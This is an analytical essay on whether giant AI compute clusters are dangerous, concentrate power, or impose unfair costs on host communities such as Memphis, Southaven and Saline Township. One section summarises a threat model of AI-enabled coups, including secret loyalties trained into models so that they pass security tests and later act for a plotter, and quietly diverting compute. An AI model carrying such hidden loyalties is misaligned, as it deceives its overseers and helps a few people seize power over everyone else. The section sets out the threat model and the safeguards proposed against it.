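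The lag is short given how unequal the clusters are. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies together owned less compute than OpenAI alone was using, though they also rented some abroad. Amazon owned more than either, but its open model is further behind than the Chinese one. Amazon may not have been trying to build the strongest model it could, but that is also a reason not to judge a company's models by how many chips it owns.

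These results fit the argument of Pilz, Heim and Brown well, since the leaders arrive first and others follow within months. They are a weaker test of the Meek Models result, because the companies behind the leading open-weight models have far more to spend than a developer with $1,000, and some of them may have learned from the outputs of closed models. The two views are compatible. If the lag stays at three months while returns diminish, the gap in loss shrinks even though the followers never catch up.

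Raschka compares published models, so the lag behind the strongest model in any laboratory is longer than the one Raschka measures. OpenAI's data on pretraining include an internal model that is ahead of GPT-6.2, its latest public model.

### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI released those data in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, argued that developers should compare models by pretraining loss and base shared safety standards on it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) then analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 models, which OpenAI tested on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

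This looks like the opposite of diminishing returns, and larger clusters can't fully explain it. In any scaling law of the form above, loss falls 7.1 times as fast only if the logarithm of effective compute grows 7.1 times as fast. If effective compute in pretraining had been tripling every year, it would now have to grow about 2,400-fold a year, and no company adds chips nearly that fast. If it had been growing by only 30% a year, sixfold growth a year would be enough.

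The second possibility is close to gw's (2026) explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. According to gw, OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and could use two years of accumulated research and spare compute at once. Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, have similar pretraining loss. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so for much of that period it had many more chips but its pretraining had hardly improved. Its models still became much more capable, largely through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

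The acceleration may also be smaller than it looks. The sample of code is small, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though he doubts it. METR's later estimates range from four to ten times, depending on how the analysts fit the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news summary. Techkoll adds that two broad indices of AI capability show no matching acceleration. As one explanation, METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, which pretraining loss does not measure. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, also writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

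OpenAI's compute grew while its loss stayed nearly flat, and later its loss fell quickly without an equally sharp rise in measured capability. Over longer periods, more compute does go with lower loss and greater capability, but these few years of data from one company show that the connection can be loose.

### From capability to risk

A model that finds more software flaws is more useful to attackers, and to that extent capability increases risk. But general scores are an imperfect guide to dangerous skills. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. That is about twice the lag Raschka found in general ability. The comparison is rough because the tests and models differ, but it suggests that a developer can be close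 to the frontier in general ability but well behind in a skill that matters for safety.

Risk also depends on who can use the model. The developer of a closed model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and cut off accounts. Once a company publishes the weights, users can remove the model's safeguards. An open model six months behind the frontier could therefore do more damage than a stronger closed one. Defenders would have had those six months to prepare, though, and much of the risk depends on whether they did.

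The opposite concern is that the developer loses control of its own model. The strongest model may then be the most dangerous even if nobody outside the company can access it. The danger also depends on how the company trained the model, so a smaller cluster does not guarantee a safer one. Lorica, summarising Anthropic's position, notes that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

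Gundlach and colleagues describe a case in which a larger cluster reduces risk. A careful developer that invests heavily and gets far ahead has longer to study a dangerous capability before everyone else acquires it. They add that the same lead would allow a small group to accumulate power. The argument also holds only if the leader is careful and spends the extra time on safety, which a large cluster does not ensure.

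### Cause, enabler or indicator?

The three comparisons show fairly clearly that a large cluster, like the dam that powers a nerve-gas factory, makes something dangerous possible but isn't dangerous in itself for that reason. If a developer spread the same compute over 23 sites, it could train much the same model, and the danger would remain. If the cluster changed hands, the danger would depend on how the new owner trained, guarded and released its models. If the chips were used to forecast the weather instead, the danger from a new model would disappear.

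Cluster size matters most when a capability is new. The first developer to reach it will probably need an exceptional amount of compute and the methods to use it. Within months, others may reach the same capability with fewer chips or download a model that has it. By then, access no longer depends on the original cluster, and closing the site would not remove the capability.

A cluster's size is only a rough indicator of danger. It limits the largest training run that the site could complete alone in a given time, but it does not show whether the owner has attempted such a run, how good the owner's methods are, or what safeguards the model has.

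## Does concentrated compute give a few companies too much power?

A company can have too much power even if every model it trains is safe. Some critics of concentrated compute worry about market power, which lets a company set prices, decide who gets chips and favour its own products. Others worry about political power, gained through lobbying, campaign money and government dependence on the company. Some also worry about direct power over people, because a company with enough capable AI could do without the employees, officials or soldiers whose cooperation powerful people have always needed.

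These kinds of power are normally limited because customers can leave, voters and courts can restrain a company, and people can refuse an order. The question is how far concentrated compute weakens these checks.

### Power over markets

When chips are scarce, the companies that have them can choose their customers as well as their prices. In *Computational Power and AI*, Vipra and Myers West described how this worked during the 2023 shortage. Microsoft was reportedly rationing chips among its own teams. Nvidia gave CoreWeave early access to its newest chip, the H100, and soon afterwards invested in the company. Some observers thought Nvidia was also limiting supplies to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were designing rival chips. The large cloud companies gave AI developers deep discounts on compute, often together with an investment, and sometimes signed them up before they had a product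 to sell.

The risk of unfair treatment is greatest when a cloud company also sells AI models. Suppose the cloud company spends $4 on the compute needed to answer a batch of requests. It charges a developer $7 for that compute, and the developer sells the answers for $10, leaving $3 for research and staff. If the cloud company raises its charge to $9 and sells its own model's answers for $8, the developer has to match that price and loses $1 on every batch. The cloud company still makes $4 on each batch it sells itself, even if its model is no better.

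Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, warned in 2023 that companies selling both compute and generative AI might discriminate against new entrants. Vipra and Myers West found that startups already considered this risk and that some chose Oracle because it did not compete with them.

A squeeze like this works only if the developer can't rent compute elsewhere. In 2023 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but OpenAI and Anthropic now both rent from several companies. Some of those suppliers own shares in Anthropic, so losses on those shares would offset some of what they gained by ruining it. But long contracts weaken the protection of having several suppliers. Anthropic has promised to pay for cloud capacity whether or not it uses it, so a cheaper offer from another company may not help it much.

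The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025) argues that the big cloud companies profit whatever happens to the price of compute. If compute stays scarce, it argues, these companies control the supply. If compute becomes cheap, they can add AI at lower cost to products people already use, such as Microsoft's office software and Google's search engine. AI Now, which also published Vipra and Myers West's study, is a research organisation critical of large technology companies.

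AI Now applies this to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that in January 2025 released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest but using a fraction of the compute. When the cost of an answer halves, total spending on compute still rises if people ask for more than twice as many answers. AI Now expected demand to grow enough to cancel out the savings. Anthropic's usage grew so fast in early 2026 that the company ran short of chips, which supports that prediction. The same growth counts against AI Now's other claim, that the technology had little market demand.

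If Microsoft and Google would do well even when compute was cheap, as AI Now argues, they must have advantages besides compute, such as their customers, their data and the software through which people reach AI. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17% on the DeepSeek news, but shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose the same day. Apple is not among the five largest owners of AI compute, but it controls the phones on which many people would use the models. One day's share prices are weak evidence, but investors seem to have expected cheaper compute to hurt the company selling chips and help the companies with users.

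Open-weight models limit some of this power, because a developer can't charge much for an ability that anyone can download a few months later. But a business that downloads a large model still needs chips to run it, and often rents them from the same cloud companies. So open weights weaken the companies that sell models more than the companies that own chips.

A larger supply of chips would reduce the power of compute owners, but frontier compute was still scarce in 2026 even though the world's stock of chips had tripled in 2025. New chipmakers also have to compete with CUDA, the Nvidia software that many programmers have written their code for. Vipra and Myers West expected the cost of switching to remain at least moderately high even if equally good software appeared.

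### Power over politics

In a 2026 Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress, political action committees linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on opposite sides of an argument about AI safety. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) think this kind of influence deserves more attention than it gets. They sympathise with residents who oppose data centres but worry that the fight over sites hides the larger problem of AI companies' wealth and political power.

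US companies are spending about $750 billion on data centres in 2026. Schneier and Sanders point out that the market for business software is about twice that size, and argue that AI companies want the even greater value that whole industries, from customer service to law, now create. A company with that ambition can tolerate losing some sites. According to Schneier and Sanders, opponents mostly defeat speculative, early-stage proposals, while well-funded projects survive. In Saline, a Michigan township of 3,000 people, local officials voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued, and the township had to accept a settlement allowing the project.

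On this view, the cluster is mainly a visible sign of power that comes from wealth. Campaign money fits well, since a company can buy political ads whether it made its money from chips, advertising or oil. Saline also fits, because the developers used power they already had to get a cluster.

The essay's suggestion that the building boom may be brief looks weaker. Schneier and Sanders point out that people can increasingly run small models on their own computers and phones. That would reduce the compute needed to answer requests, but it would have much less effect on the compute needed to train the strongest models. Anthropic evidently does not expect a short boom, as it has signed contracts that can bind it for a decade. If frontier compute stays scarce, a developer can't easily replace the capacity it loses when a site is blocked, so local opponents have more influence than Schneier and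 Sanders allow.

They also dismiss the dispute between Anthropic and OpenAI as more marketing than principle, because both companies benefit when people believe that AI is extremely powerful, but they give no direct evidence of motive. If the disagreement is sincere, the two rich companies may restrain each other, whereas a single company would have no rival to restrain it. Voters could still lose out, because the companies would be choosing what the campaign was about.

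Companies that control compute have more direct power when a government depends on them for it, because the government then has a reason not to offend them. In 2023 Britain planned to spend £100 million on AI chips, while Amazon had announced a $35 billion investment in data centres in Virginia alone. Vipra and Myers West add that an early US plan for shared research compute would probably have required a contract with one of the large cloud companies.

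Governments that want the investment are also in a weak position. AI Now Institute researchers say companies make states and towns compete to offer them tax breaks, and use high forecasts of electricity demand to persuade national governments to speed up new power plants.

AI companies and governments depend on each other, and a company becomes more dependent once it has built a data center, which it can't easily move. The owner of a running gigawatt site needs a grid connection, permits and a tolerable tax bill for many years, and the government can change the terms. The company's bargaining power is therefore greatest before construction, when it can still threaten to build elsewhere.

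### Power without other people's cooperation

Even a dictator needs other people to carry out orders. When hardline Soviet officials tried to seize power in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. Employees can restrain a company in a similar way. Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military in 2018, after thousands of its workers protested.

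Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced enough AI could remove this check. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that other people buy, so that military robots pass every security test and later join a coup. Or a few people in a company or government could have sole access to an AI that is better than any human at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and use it to gather power until they were ready to take control.

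Compute matters most in the last case, because training such a model before anyone else does takes a great deal of it, and rising costs reduce the number of developers who can compete. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also expect that a developer could pull far ahead once AI does most AI research, since its models would then help build their successors.

Compute also limits how many copies of the model can work at once. If each copy needed a whole H100-equivalent, Colossus 1 could run about 300,000 copies day and night, or three million if each chip could support ten. A company leader who took all of the chips away from customers would cause an obvious outage. But few people outside OpenAI would notice if a leader diverted 5% of the compute the company was using at the end of 2025, which was about 87,000 H100-equivalents.

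The other two routes depend less on owning a large cluster. A developer trains a secret loyalty into a model, and the loyalty remains when the buyer runs the model on different chips. A head of state may be able to order companies to hand over their models and compute.

Rival developers are some protection against a plot to take over a country using AI. If several companies have AI of similar strength, those outside the plot can help detect or resist it. A three-month lead may be too short for a takeover, though it might be enough if AI were greatly speeding up research. Defenders would benefit from open-weight models only if they also had enough chips to run them.

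A very large cluster is also easy to find and hard to defend. It needs technicians and usually a connection to the public grid, so a government could cut off a rebellious company's electricity or send in the police, though this wouldn't help if the plotter commanded the police. Splitting the cluster across many sites would make it harder to shut down, so one giant site may be safer in this respect than 23 smaller ones.

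Nobody has attempted a coup of this kind, and the argument depends on AI that can replace people in nearly every role a coup requires. Software alone can't occupy a parliament building, so the plotters would still need robots or obedient soldiers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards that don't require smaller clusters. They want developers to check models for secret loyalties and give several independent groups access to the strongest ones. They also want governments to buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

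### Is the owner of a cluster a master?

Republican philosophers would object to the companies' power even if the companies never misused it. Their tradition goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. Philip Pettit, who developed its modern form, summarises it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003). He argues that you are free only if nobody is in a position to interfere with you whenever they like and get away with it. Pettit calls that position domination, and a person whose kind master leaves them alone is still dominated.

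*A dialogue on republicanism* (Mantzavinos, 2021) illustrates the idea with Nora from Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Her husband adores her and lets her do almost anything she wants. But nineteenth-century law would let him stop her at any time, so she can do what she wants only while he is in a good mood.

*Market Freedom as Antipower* (Taylor, 2013) sets out Pettit's three conditions for domination. One party must be able to interfere with another, to do so "with impunity and at will", and to affect choices that the other could otherwise make. A cluster's owner meets these conditions to very different degrees, depending on who the other party is.

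SpaceX comes close to meeting those conditions in its dealings with Anthropic, because it will soon be able to end the Colossus 1 deal at short notice and expects to replace Anthropic easily. But Anthropic can also leave, and it has other suppliers. Republicans care about the freedom of people, so a large company's dependence on a supplier matters to them mainly because of the people who rely on that company.

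Researchers who want to use unreleased models may be in a weaker position. *It is time for a New Deal for mathematics* (2026) accuses AI companies of creating a patronage system around access to their models, which could close off research to all but a few well-connected people. Under such a system, a mathematician who hopes for access has a reason not to criticise the company, even if it has made no threats. Pettit objects to this kind of caution. Compute contributes to the problem because a university can't train a comparable model itself, but the company grants or withholds access to the model, not to compute.

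It is harder to say whether the companies dominate everyone else. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that they do in Pettit's sense, because people affected by a new model have no practical way to contest its release. However, Pettit's 1996 definition counts only more or less intentional attempts to worsen someone's choices as interference. A company whose model puts translators out of work has harmed them without trying to restrict their choices. The charge of domination is stronger where a company could deliberately manipulate people, for example by changing what its chatbot tells users about an election.

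A company can have that power without a frontier cluster. Hamilton (2025) argues in *Digital Domination* that the algorithms that choose advertisements and social media posts are a source of domination, because they can shape what people think and their users have little power over them. Companies got this influence from their users and data before anyone built a gigawatt data centre.

Some philosophers doubt that domination is a separate wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* traces this objection to William Paley in 1785. On this account, people want security against interference, and a master who is certain never to interfere takes nothing away from them. Pettit replies that people can be made secure either by making the master a better person or by reducing his power over them, but that only the second leaves them free.

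If security is all that matters, a company could solve the problem by hiring careful leaders and keeping its promises, but on Pettit's view those promises are not enough as long as the company can withdraw them.

Republicans also disagree about what makes power acceptable. Some require only that reliable, publicly known rules control it, while others think the people subject to it must control it, directly or indirectly. A rental contract that a court will enforce could satisfy the first view. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) is closer to the second. It argues that companies can adopt fairer procedures and still lack authority, because no political community gave them the right to make the rules.

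Taylor gives competition a larger role than most republicans do. He quotes Adam Smith's observation that a tradesman with a hundred or a thousand customers does not depend entirely on any one. The only employer in a town can mistreat its workers because they can't leave, and a second employer takes away some of that power. By this test, people who pay for a chatbot are fairly free, since they can switch to another.

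A handful of competitors may still be too few for exit to be effective. Taylor describes American cities where several hospitals coordinate nurses' pay, so a nurse gains little by changing employers. A few AI companies could act in a similar way without sharing a cluster. Exit also doesn't help people who aren't customers, such as residents near a data centre or workers whose jobs are at risk. They need legal protection. Political influence therefore matters a great deal to the republican argument, because a company that can write its own rules has escaped the main check on its power over people who can't leave.

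Control over AI is also more divided than the size of the clusters suggests. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes a chain of control that runs from the model through the compute and the application to its use, and finds that no organisation holds all of it. At Colossus 1, SpaceX owns the chips, Anthropic decides which models run on them, and other businesses decide what to do with the answers. Political thinkers in the republican tradition have long favoured dividing power in this way. But some companies hold much more of the chain than others. Google designs chips, owns a quarter of the world's AI compute, trains frontier models and delivers them through its own search engine, so it has fewer outsiders to satisfy than a company that only rents out chips.

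A kinder owner would help the farmers below the dam in the earlier example only while the kindness lasted. An enforceable right to the water would make them less dependent even if the dam and its owner stayed the same. Likewise, a developer with an enforceable right to its compute would depend less on the cluster owner's goodwill, however large the cluster was.

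## Are the costs to host communities fair?

People who live next to a cluster can't protect themselves by switching to a competitor, so they depend on regulators, courts and local officials.

Neighbours complain that they pay higher bills or breathe dirtier air while most of the benefits go elsewhere. They also complain that they had no real chance to learn about the project, object to it or refuse it. The first complaint is about the outcome and the second is about the procedure. Either can be justified without the other, because a town can get a good deal through a bad procedure or approve a bad deal openly by majority vote.

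### Electricity bills

When a utility builds a power plant or a transmission line, it recovers the cost from its customers over decades, and a regulator decides how much each group of customers pays. A new cluster can raise other customers' bills if they have to pay for part of what the utility builds to serve it. The cluster's added demand can also raise wholesale electricity prices across the region.

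Households in Virginia, long the centre of the data-centre industry, will pay 55% of a nearly $8 billion infrastructure plan by the utility Dominion, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Virginia’s Data Center Alley Is a Cautionary Tale for Equity and Climate*. In neighbouring Washington, D.C., retail electricity prices rose 23.7% in the year to February 2026, the largest increase in the country. Neither figure isolates the effect of data centres, since utilities also replace old lines and pay for fuel. Schneier and Sanders think the war with Iran has affected energy prices more visibly than data centres have, though it began too late to explain the rise in Washington. A 2026 study by Fernando Alvarez and colleagues provides better evidence. It found that new data centres raise local electricity prices and also bring measurable economic activity, according to Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and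 Weber (2026) in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*.

A large customer can lower everyone else's bills, though. Suppose a utility has to recover $1 billion a year for its plants and lines and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it charges 10 cents for each one. A new cluster then buys another 5 billion a year. If serving it adds $300 million to the utility's annual costs, the charge falls to 8.7 cents, because the cluster helps pay for the existing system. If serving it adds $800 million, the charge rises to 12 cents. If the cluster then closes before the new plants are paid off, the remaining customers pay 18 cents.

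Regulators can prevent much of this by requiring the cluster's operator to sign a long contract and pay for whatever the utility builds to serve it. Oracle has said it will pay its own electricity costs at its Michigan site and invest in battery storage, according to WJR's *Oracle Details Benefits, Resource Plans for Saline Data Center Project* (2026).

The regional price of power depends on total demand, so ten 100 MW sites on one grid raise it about as much as a single gigawatt site. The cost of new lines depends more on the size of each site, because a small site can sometimes use spare capacity on existing lines.

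### Water, noise and land

Many data centres cool their machines by evaporating water, and a large one can use hundreds of thousands of gallons a day. The households in a township of 2,300 people use about 200,000 gallons a day, so one site can use more water than all the homes around it.

Data centres use little of the country's water. US data centres consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, according to Gioino (2026), in *Americans would rather live near a nuclear power plant*. That is about a gallon a week for each American. But a small national total doesn't help a town whose wells are running low. Data centres' electricity use is more significant nationally, at 4.4% of the US total and possibly 12% by 2028.

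Operators can avoid most of the water use with a closed cooling loop, which is filled once and recirculates the same water. But this usually takes more electricity, so reducing the strain on a local well can add to pollution from a power plant somewhere else.

Cooling fans and gas turbines also make noise day and night. In August 2026, Michigan residents sued Hyperscale Data over constant noise from its data centre (Mogg, 2026, *Residents In Michigan Are Suing A Data Center Over Noise Pollution*). Noise grows more slowly than the size of a site. Ten times as many identical fans add 10 decibels, which most people hear as about twice as loud. A giant site is therefore worse for its nearest neighbours than a small one, but splitting it into ten small sites would disturb many more people.

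The amount of land used depends mostly on total demand, but a large campus takes all of its land from one community and can turn a farming area into an industrial one.

### Air pollution

Most of the air pollution from a grid-powered cluster comes from power plants, which may be far away. Hernandez-Cortes and her colleagues combined data on 5,105 data-centre campuses with estimates of how much pollution an extra unit of electricity causes in each of 13 US regions. The average new data centre needed 21 MW in 2010–2023 and needs about 100 MW in 2024–2030. The local air pollution from generating its electricity does about $4.9 million of damage a year, up from $1.2 million.

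They attribute about 97% of the projected growth in pollution between 2024 and 2030 to greater electricity use, and only about 3% to changes in where companies build. The 3% is small because current plans hardly change the mix of clean and dirty regions, so it doesn't support their conclusion that steering data centres towards better locations would do little. A different plan could change the damage a lot, because they estimate local damage at $3.76 to $17.06 per megawatt-hour, depending on the region. At those rates, a gigawatt site running at two-thirds of its capacity would do about $22 million of damage a year in the cleanest region and $100 million in the dirtiest.

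Ten small sites on the same grid would cause the same pollution as one large site. But a developer that wants a gigawatt sooner than the grid can supply it may generate its own power with on-site gas turbines, which release exhaust near residents. This is much more likely at a giant site than at a small one.

### Memphis and Southaven

In June 2024 the Memphis Chamber of Commerce announced that xAI (now SpaceXAI) would build what became Colossus 1. Local officials had been negotiating privately with the company for months, according to *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, by the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC). SELC represents the project's opponents, so its account is partisan, but it gives a detailed timeline.

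Gas turbines soon appeared at the site. When SELC asked the county health department for the turbines' permits in August, there were none. xAI applied in January 2025 to run 15 turbines. Aerial photographs in April showed 35. The mayor said only 15 were running, but thermal images taken later that month showed more than 30 running.

Hundreds of people attended a public meeting about xAI's turbine permit, and everyone who commented opposed it. After the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, threatened to sue, xAI removed the turbines that its application did not cover. The county approved the other 15 in July 2025.

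For Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines across the state line from Memphis, in Southaven, Mississippi. The state regulator had told the company that it didn't need a permit, because each turbine sat on a trailer and would stay for less than a year. By the end of 2025, xAI had installed 27 turbines with a capacity of 495 MW, according to the NAACP's lawsuit. Residents learned of the turbines when they began to hear them.

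The NAACP, which sued in April 2026, alleges that the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year (Stan 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (Tom's Hardware) reports the alleged amount as more than 5,000 tons, along with 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. The number of turbines had risen to 57 by June, which may explain some of the difference.

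These are allegations about emissions, and there is much less evidence about the air people breathe. SELC cites a study of NASA data that found a 3% rise in nitrogen dioxide after xAI arrived in Memphis, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

Mississippi gave xAI a permit for 41 turbines in March 2026. Nobody had spoken in favour of it at a three-hour public hearing in February. According to the NAACP (2026), the state also refused to move a hearing that fell on Election Day and was nearly three hours from the affected communities.

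The federal government sided with xAI in the lawsuit. DiGangi (2026) reported in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* that the Defense Department called the data centre critical to national security. In October, xAI told an appeals court that the US military relied on its model Grok for targeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

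On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown nevertheless rejected the government's attempt to end the case, and on 30 October she rejected the company's, so the case can now proceed. She accepted that the regulator had told xAI the turbines were exempt, but ruled that this did not bind the court and that the plant was not a "mobile source" under federal rules.

The NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation, the total would be about $3.4 million a day. SpaceX's original contract with Anthropic is worth about $41 million a day. A company with contracts of that size can afford to install turbines before settling disputes over permits.

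Memphis has tried to make the outcome fairer with an ordinance that reserves a quarter of its tax revenue from xAI for the communities closest to the sites. But the ordinance can do little for people in Southaven, who live beside the turbines but in a different state. It also can't make the process fair, because residents of both cities found out about the turbines only after xAI had installed them.

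### Saline Township

Saline Township is a farming community of about 2,300 people in Michigan. In 2025 the developer Related Digital asked it to rezone farmland for a data center campus of more than a gigawatt, to serve Oracle and OpenAI. On 10 September the township board rejected the request 4–1. The treasurer said that the project conflicted with the township's plan for its land and that the fire department wasn't ready for it.

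Related Digital and the landowners sued two days later, accusing the township of exclusionary zoning, which means unreasonably shutting out a legitimate use of land. Planet Detroit (2025) reported that the township was vulnerable to this claim because it had no industrial land. The township's lawyers warned of damages, and officials heard about a $50 million judgment against another Michigan community. The township collected about $754,000 a year in property tax, according to Saline Summit's *Saline Township Major Data Center Project to Proceed*, so a judgment of that size would have equaled about 66 years of that revenue.

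The board agreed to settle after more than two hours in closed session with its lawyers. The township's attorney called the settlement "the lesser of two evils". The developer promised $14 million for farmland preservation, community projects and fire services. It also accepted a noise limit of 55 decibels and agreed not to expand the site or use water for cooling.

Residents have since tried several ways to undo it:

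- Kathryn Haushalter, who lives 256 yards from the site, claimed that the board had approved the settlement in secret. The township replied that the vote was public and that a clerical error made it look otherwise. A judge refused to let her join the case.
- In January 2026 the board reversed an earlier decision to rezone the land, which blocked a referendum on it. Construction could continue anyway under the settlement, as ClickOnDetroit's *Saline Township residents frustrated after zoning vote blocks referendum* (2026) reported.
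- In August Haushalter asked the state to deny the project's tax break because the township had skipped a required public hearing, according to Michigan Advance's *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break* (2026).

The settlement obliged the township to approve the tax break. News reports at the time described a $7 billion project. By July 2026, Oracle was asking for a 50% reduction for 12 years on a project worth $43 billion. The board tried to limit the reduction to $4.8 billion of the project's value. Within days, its lawyers advised that the cap would violate the settlement, and the board voted 5–0 to remove it (Planet Detroit, 2026). If the tax is proportional to value, this cost the public about $130 million a year.

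The law Related Digital used has a reasonable purpose. Without limits on exclusionary zoning, every town could refuse the factories, waste plants and cheap housing that its region needs. The landowners also had a right to be heard, and an elected board accepted the settlement. But the developer risked its legal fees and perhaps the project, while the township risked bankruptcy, so the board's agreement is weak evidence that the community consented.

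Local officials can also lose their jobs over such decisions. Figueroa Nogueira (2026) reports in *Residents and officials feeling powerless in Michigan data center fights* that at least 28 in Michigan have faced recall efforts over data centres. Some told her they had little power to keep the projects out. Secrecy makes their position worse, because residents who learn of a project only after private talks will doubt even a good agreement.

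### Tax revenue and jobs

A data centre can bring in a lot of tax revenue because it is full of expensive machines. Its small number of jobs can also help the local budget, since few new residents move in and the government doesn't have to spend much on extra schools, roads or police. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, collects hundreds of millions of dollars a year in tax from them and has cut its tax rate for homeowners.

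Saline could benefit in a similar way. Bridge Michigan's *Massive data center wins local tax break* reports that the site would generate about $294 million a year in taxes at its full valuation and $147 million after the tax break. Of that $147 million, about $105 million would go to state and local education and $27 million to the county, leaving only $15 million for all other recipients, including the township that would host the site. The project may therefore be a poor deal for its closest neighbours even if it is a good one for Michigan's schools.

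The jobs are harder to defend as a reason for the tax break. *Saline Township data center* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that the developers promised 2,500 construction jobs but only 450 permanent jobs on site. The tax break is therefore worth about $327,000 a year per permanent on-site job. Including the 1,500 jobs the developers expect elsewhere in the county would lower that figure, but such estimates are difficult to check. *As data centers grow in Michigan, officials ask* (Gardner, 2026) reports that Michigan created these tax breaks for manufacturers that employ many people.

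A tax break makes sense if the company would otherwise build elsewhere. Construction at Saline began in February, five months before the board approved the break, but the settlement had already promised it, so the timing is weak evidence that the company would have built there anyway.

### Who lives near the sites?

Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, describes the fight over data centres as part of a much older struggle against environmental racism, and reports that they are more likely to be in communities of colour. National data support this for older sites but not for planned ones. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues compared census tracts, which are neighbourhoods of a few thousand people:

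| Census tracts | Median income | Poverty rate | Non-Hispanic white | People per square km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre opened 2010–2023 | $95,216 | 14% | 50% | 1,534 |
| Data centre opened 2024–2025 | $112,908 | 9% | 55% | 610 |
| Data centre planned for 2026–2030 | $91,608 | 11% | 60% | 383 |
| No data centre | about $85,700 | 14% | 58% | about 2,080 |

EDGI's *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* looked at people living within a mile of a set of data centres. They were disproportionately people of colour, and their air was more polluted than the national median, but they were usually not disproportionately poor. This fits the first row of the table fairly well.

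National averages count a small data centre in a rich suburb the same as Colossus 2, so they can't show whether the dirtiest sites are in poorer areas or areas with more Black residents. Tens of thousands of people live, work, study or worship near the Southaven turbines, and the NAACP says in its complaint that Black people make up a much larger share of the population there than nationally. One case doesn't establish a national pattern, but Southaven's residents may have been treated unfairly whether or not there is one.

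The clearest trend in the table is that fewer people live near each planned site, which reduces the total harm from noise and exhaust. But Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues point out that small communities probably have fewer lawyers and planners to negotiate with a large company. Moving to rural areas could therefore improve outcomes on average but make the process less fair.

*Data Center Blocking Ain't Class Warfare* found that almost one in five proposed data centres met resistance in neighbourhoods below the median for wealth, compared with fewer than one in 25 in the wealthiest quarter. Geoff Holtzman, a bioethicist and data scientist, published it as scienceandpower. He matched 1,479 operating, proposed and cancelled data centres with census data to test some writers' view that the opposition comes from educated, middle-class people protecting their neighbourhoods. The median income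 was $105,000 near operating sites, $89,000 near proposed ones and $84,000 near cancelled ones.

Holtzman also found that 58.5% of cancelled or suspended projects had faced resistance, compared with 16.5% of those still going ahead. This doesn't show that protest stopped them, because residents may find it easier to defeat projects that were already weak. He did the work in a day and called it "non-rigorous". His comparison also misses any project that a rich town kept out before a company announced it, and proposals in poorer areas may be larger or closer to homes. His analysis is still better evidence than the intuition he was testing, and it makes it hard to dismiss the opposition as a concern only of the wealthy.

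A household a hundred miles from a cluster may pay for a new transmission line through its electricity bill. Poor households spend a larger share of their income on electricity than rich ones do. The incomes of a site's neighbours are therefore little help in judging whether its effect on bills is fair.

### Would a steelworks be any different?

In Gibraltar, Michigan, developers want to put a 100 MW data centre on the site of a former steelworks. They sued the city after it passed a temporary ban on data centres (Allnutt, 2026, *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium*). One question is whether the neighbours would have preferred another steelworks.

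A steel plant that used as much electricity as the largest AI clusters would be enormous. An electric furnace needs roughly 500 kilowatt-hours to melt a tonne of steel, so a gigawatt plant running at two-thirds of capacity could make nearly 12 million tonnes a year, about a seventh of US output. It would put the same strain on the grid as a cluster and raise the same question about who pays for new lines. Its neighbours would probably have more dust, noise and heavy traffic than a data centre's neighbours would, unless the data centre ran its own turbines.

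But the steelworks would employ far more people. The AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* cites an Indiana utility's finding that data centres create 100 times fewer jobs per unit of power than other industries. The gap with steel would be smaller, since steelmaking also uses a lot of electricity, but still large. Residents of a steel town can put up with the smoke because it comes with wages, whereas a data centre's neighbours have to get their share of the benefits through taxes or direct payments. A large tax break takes away much of that share.

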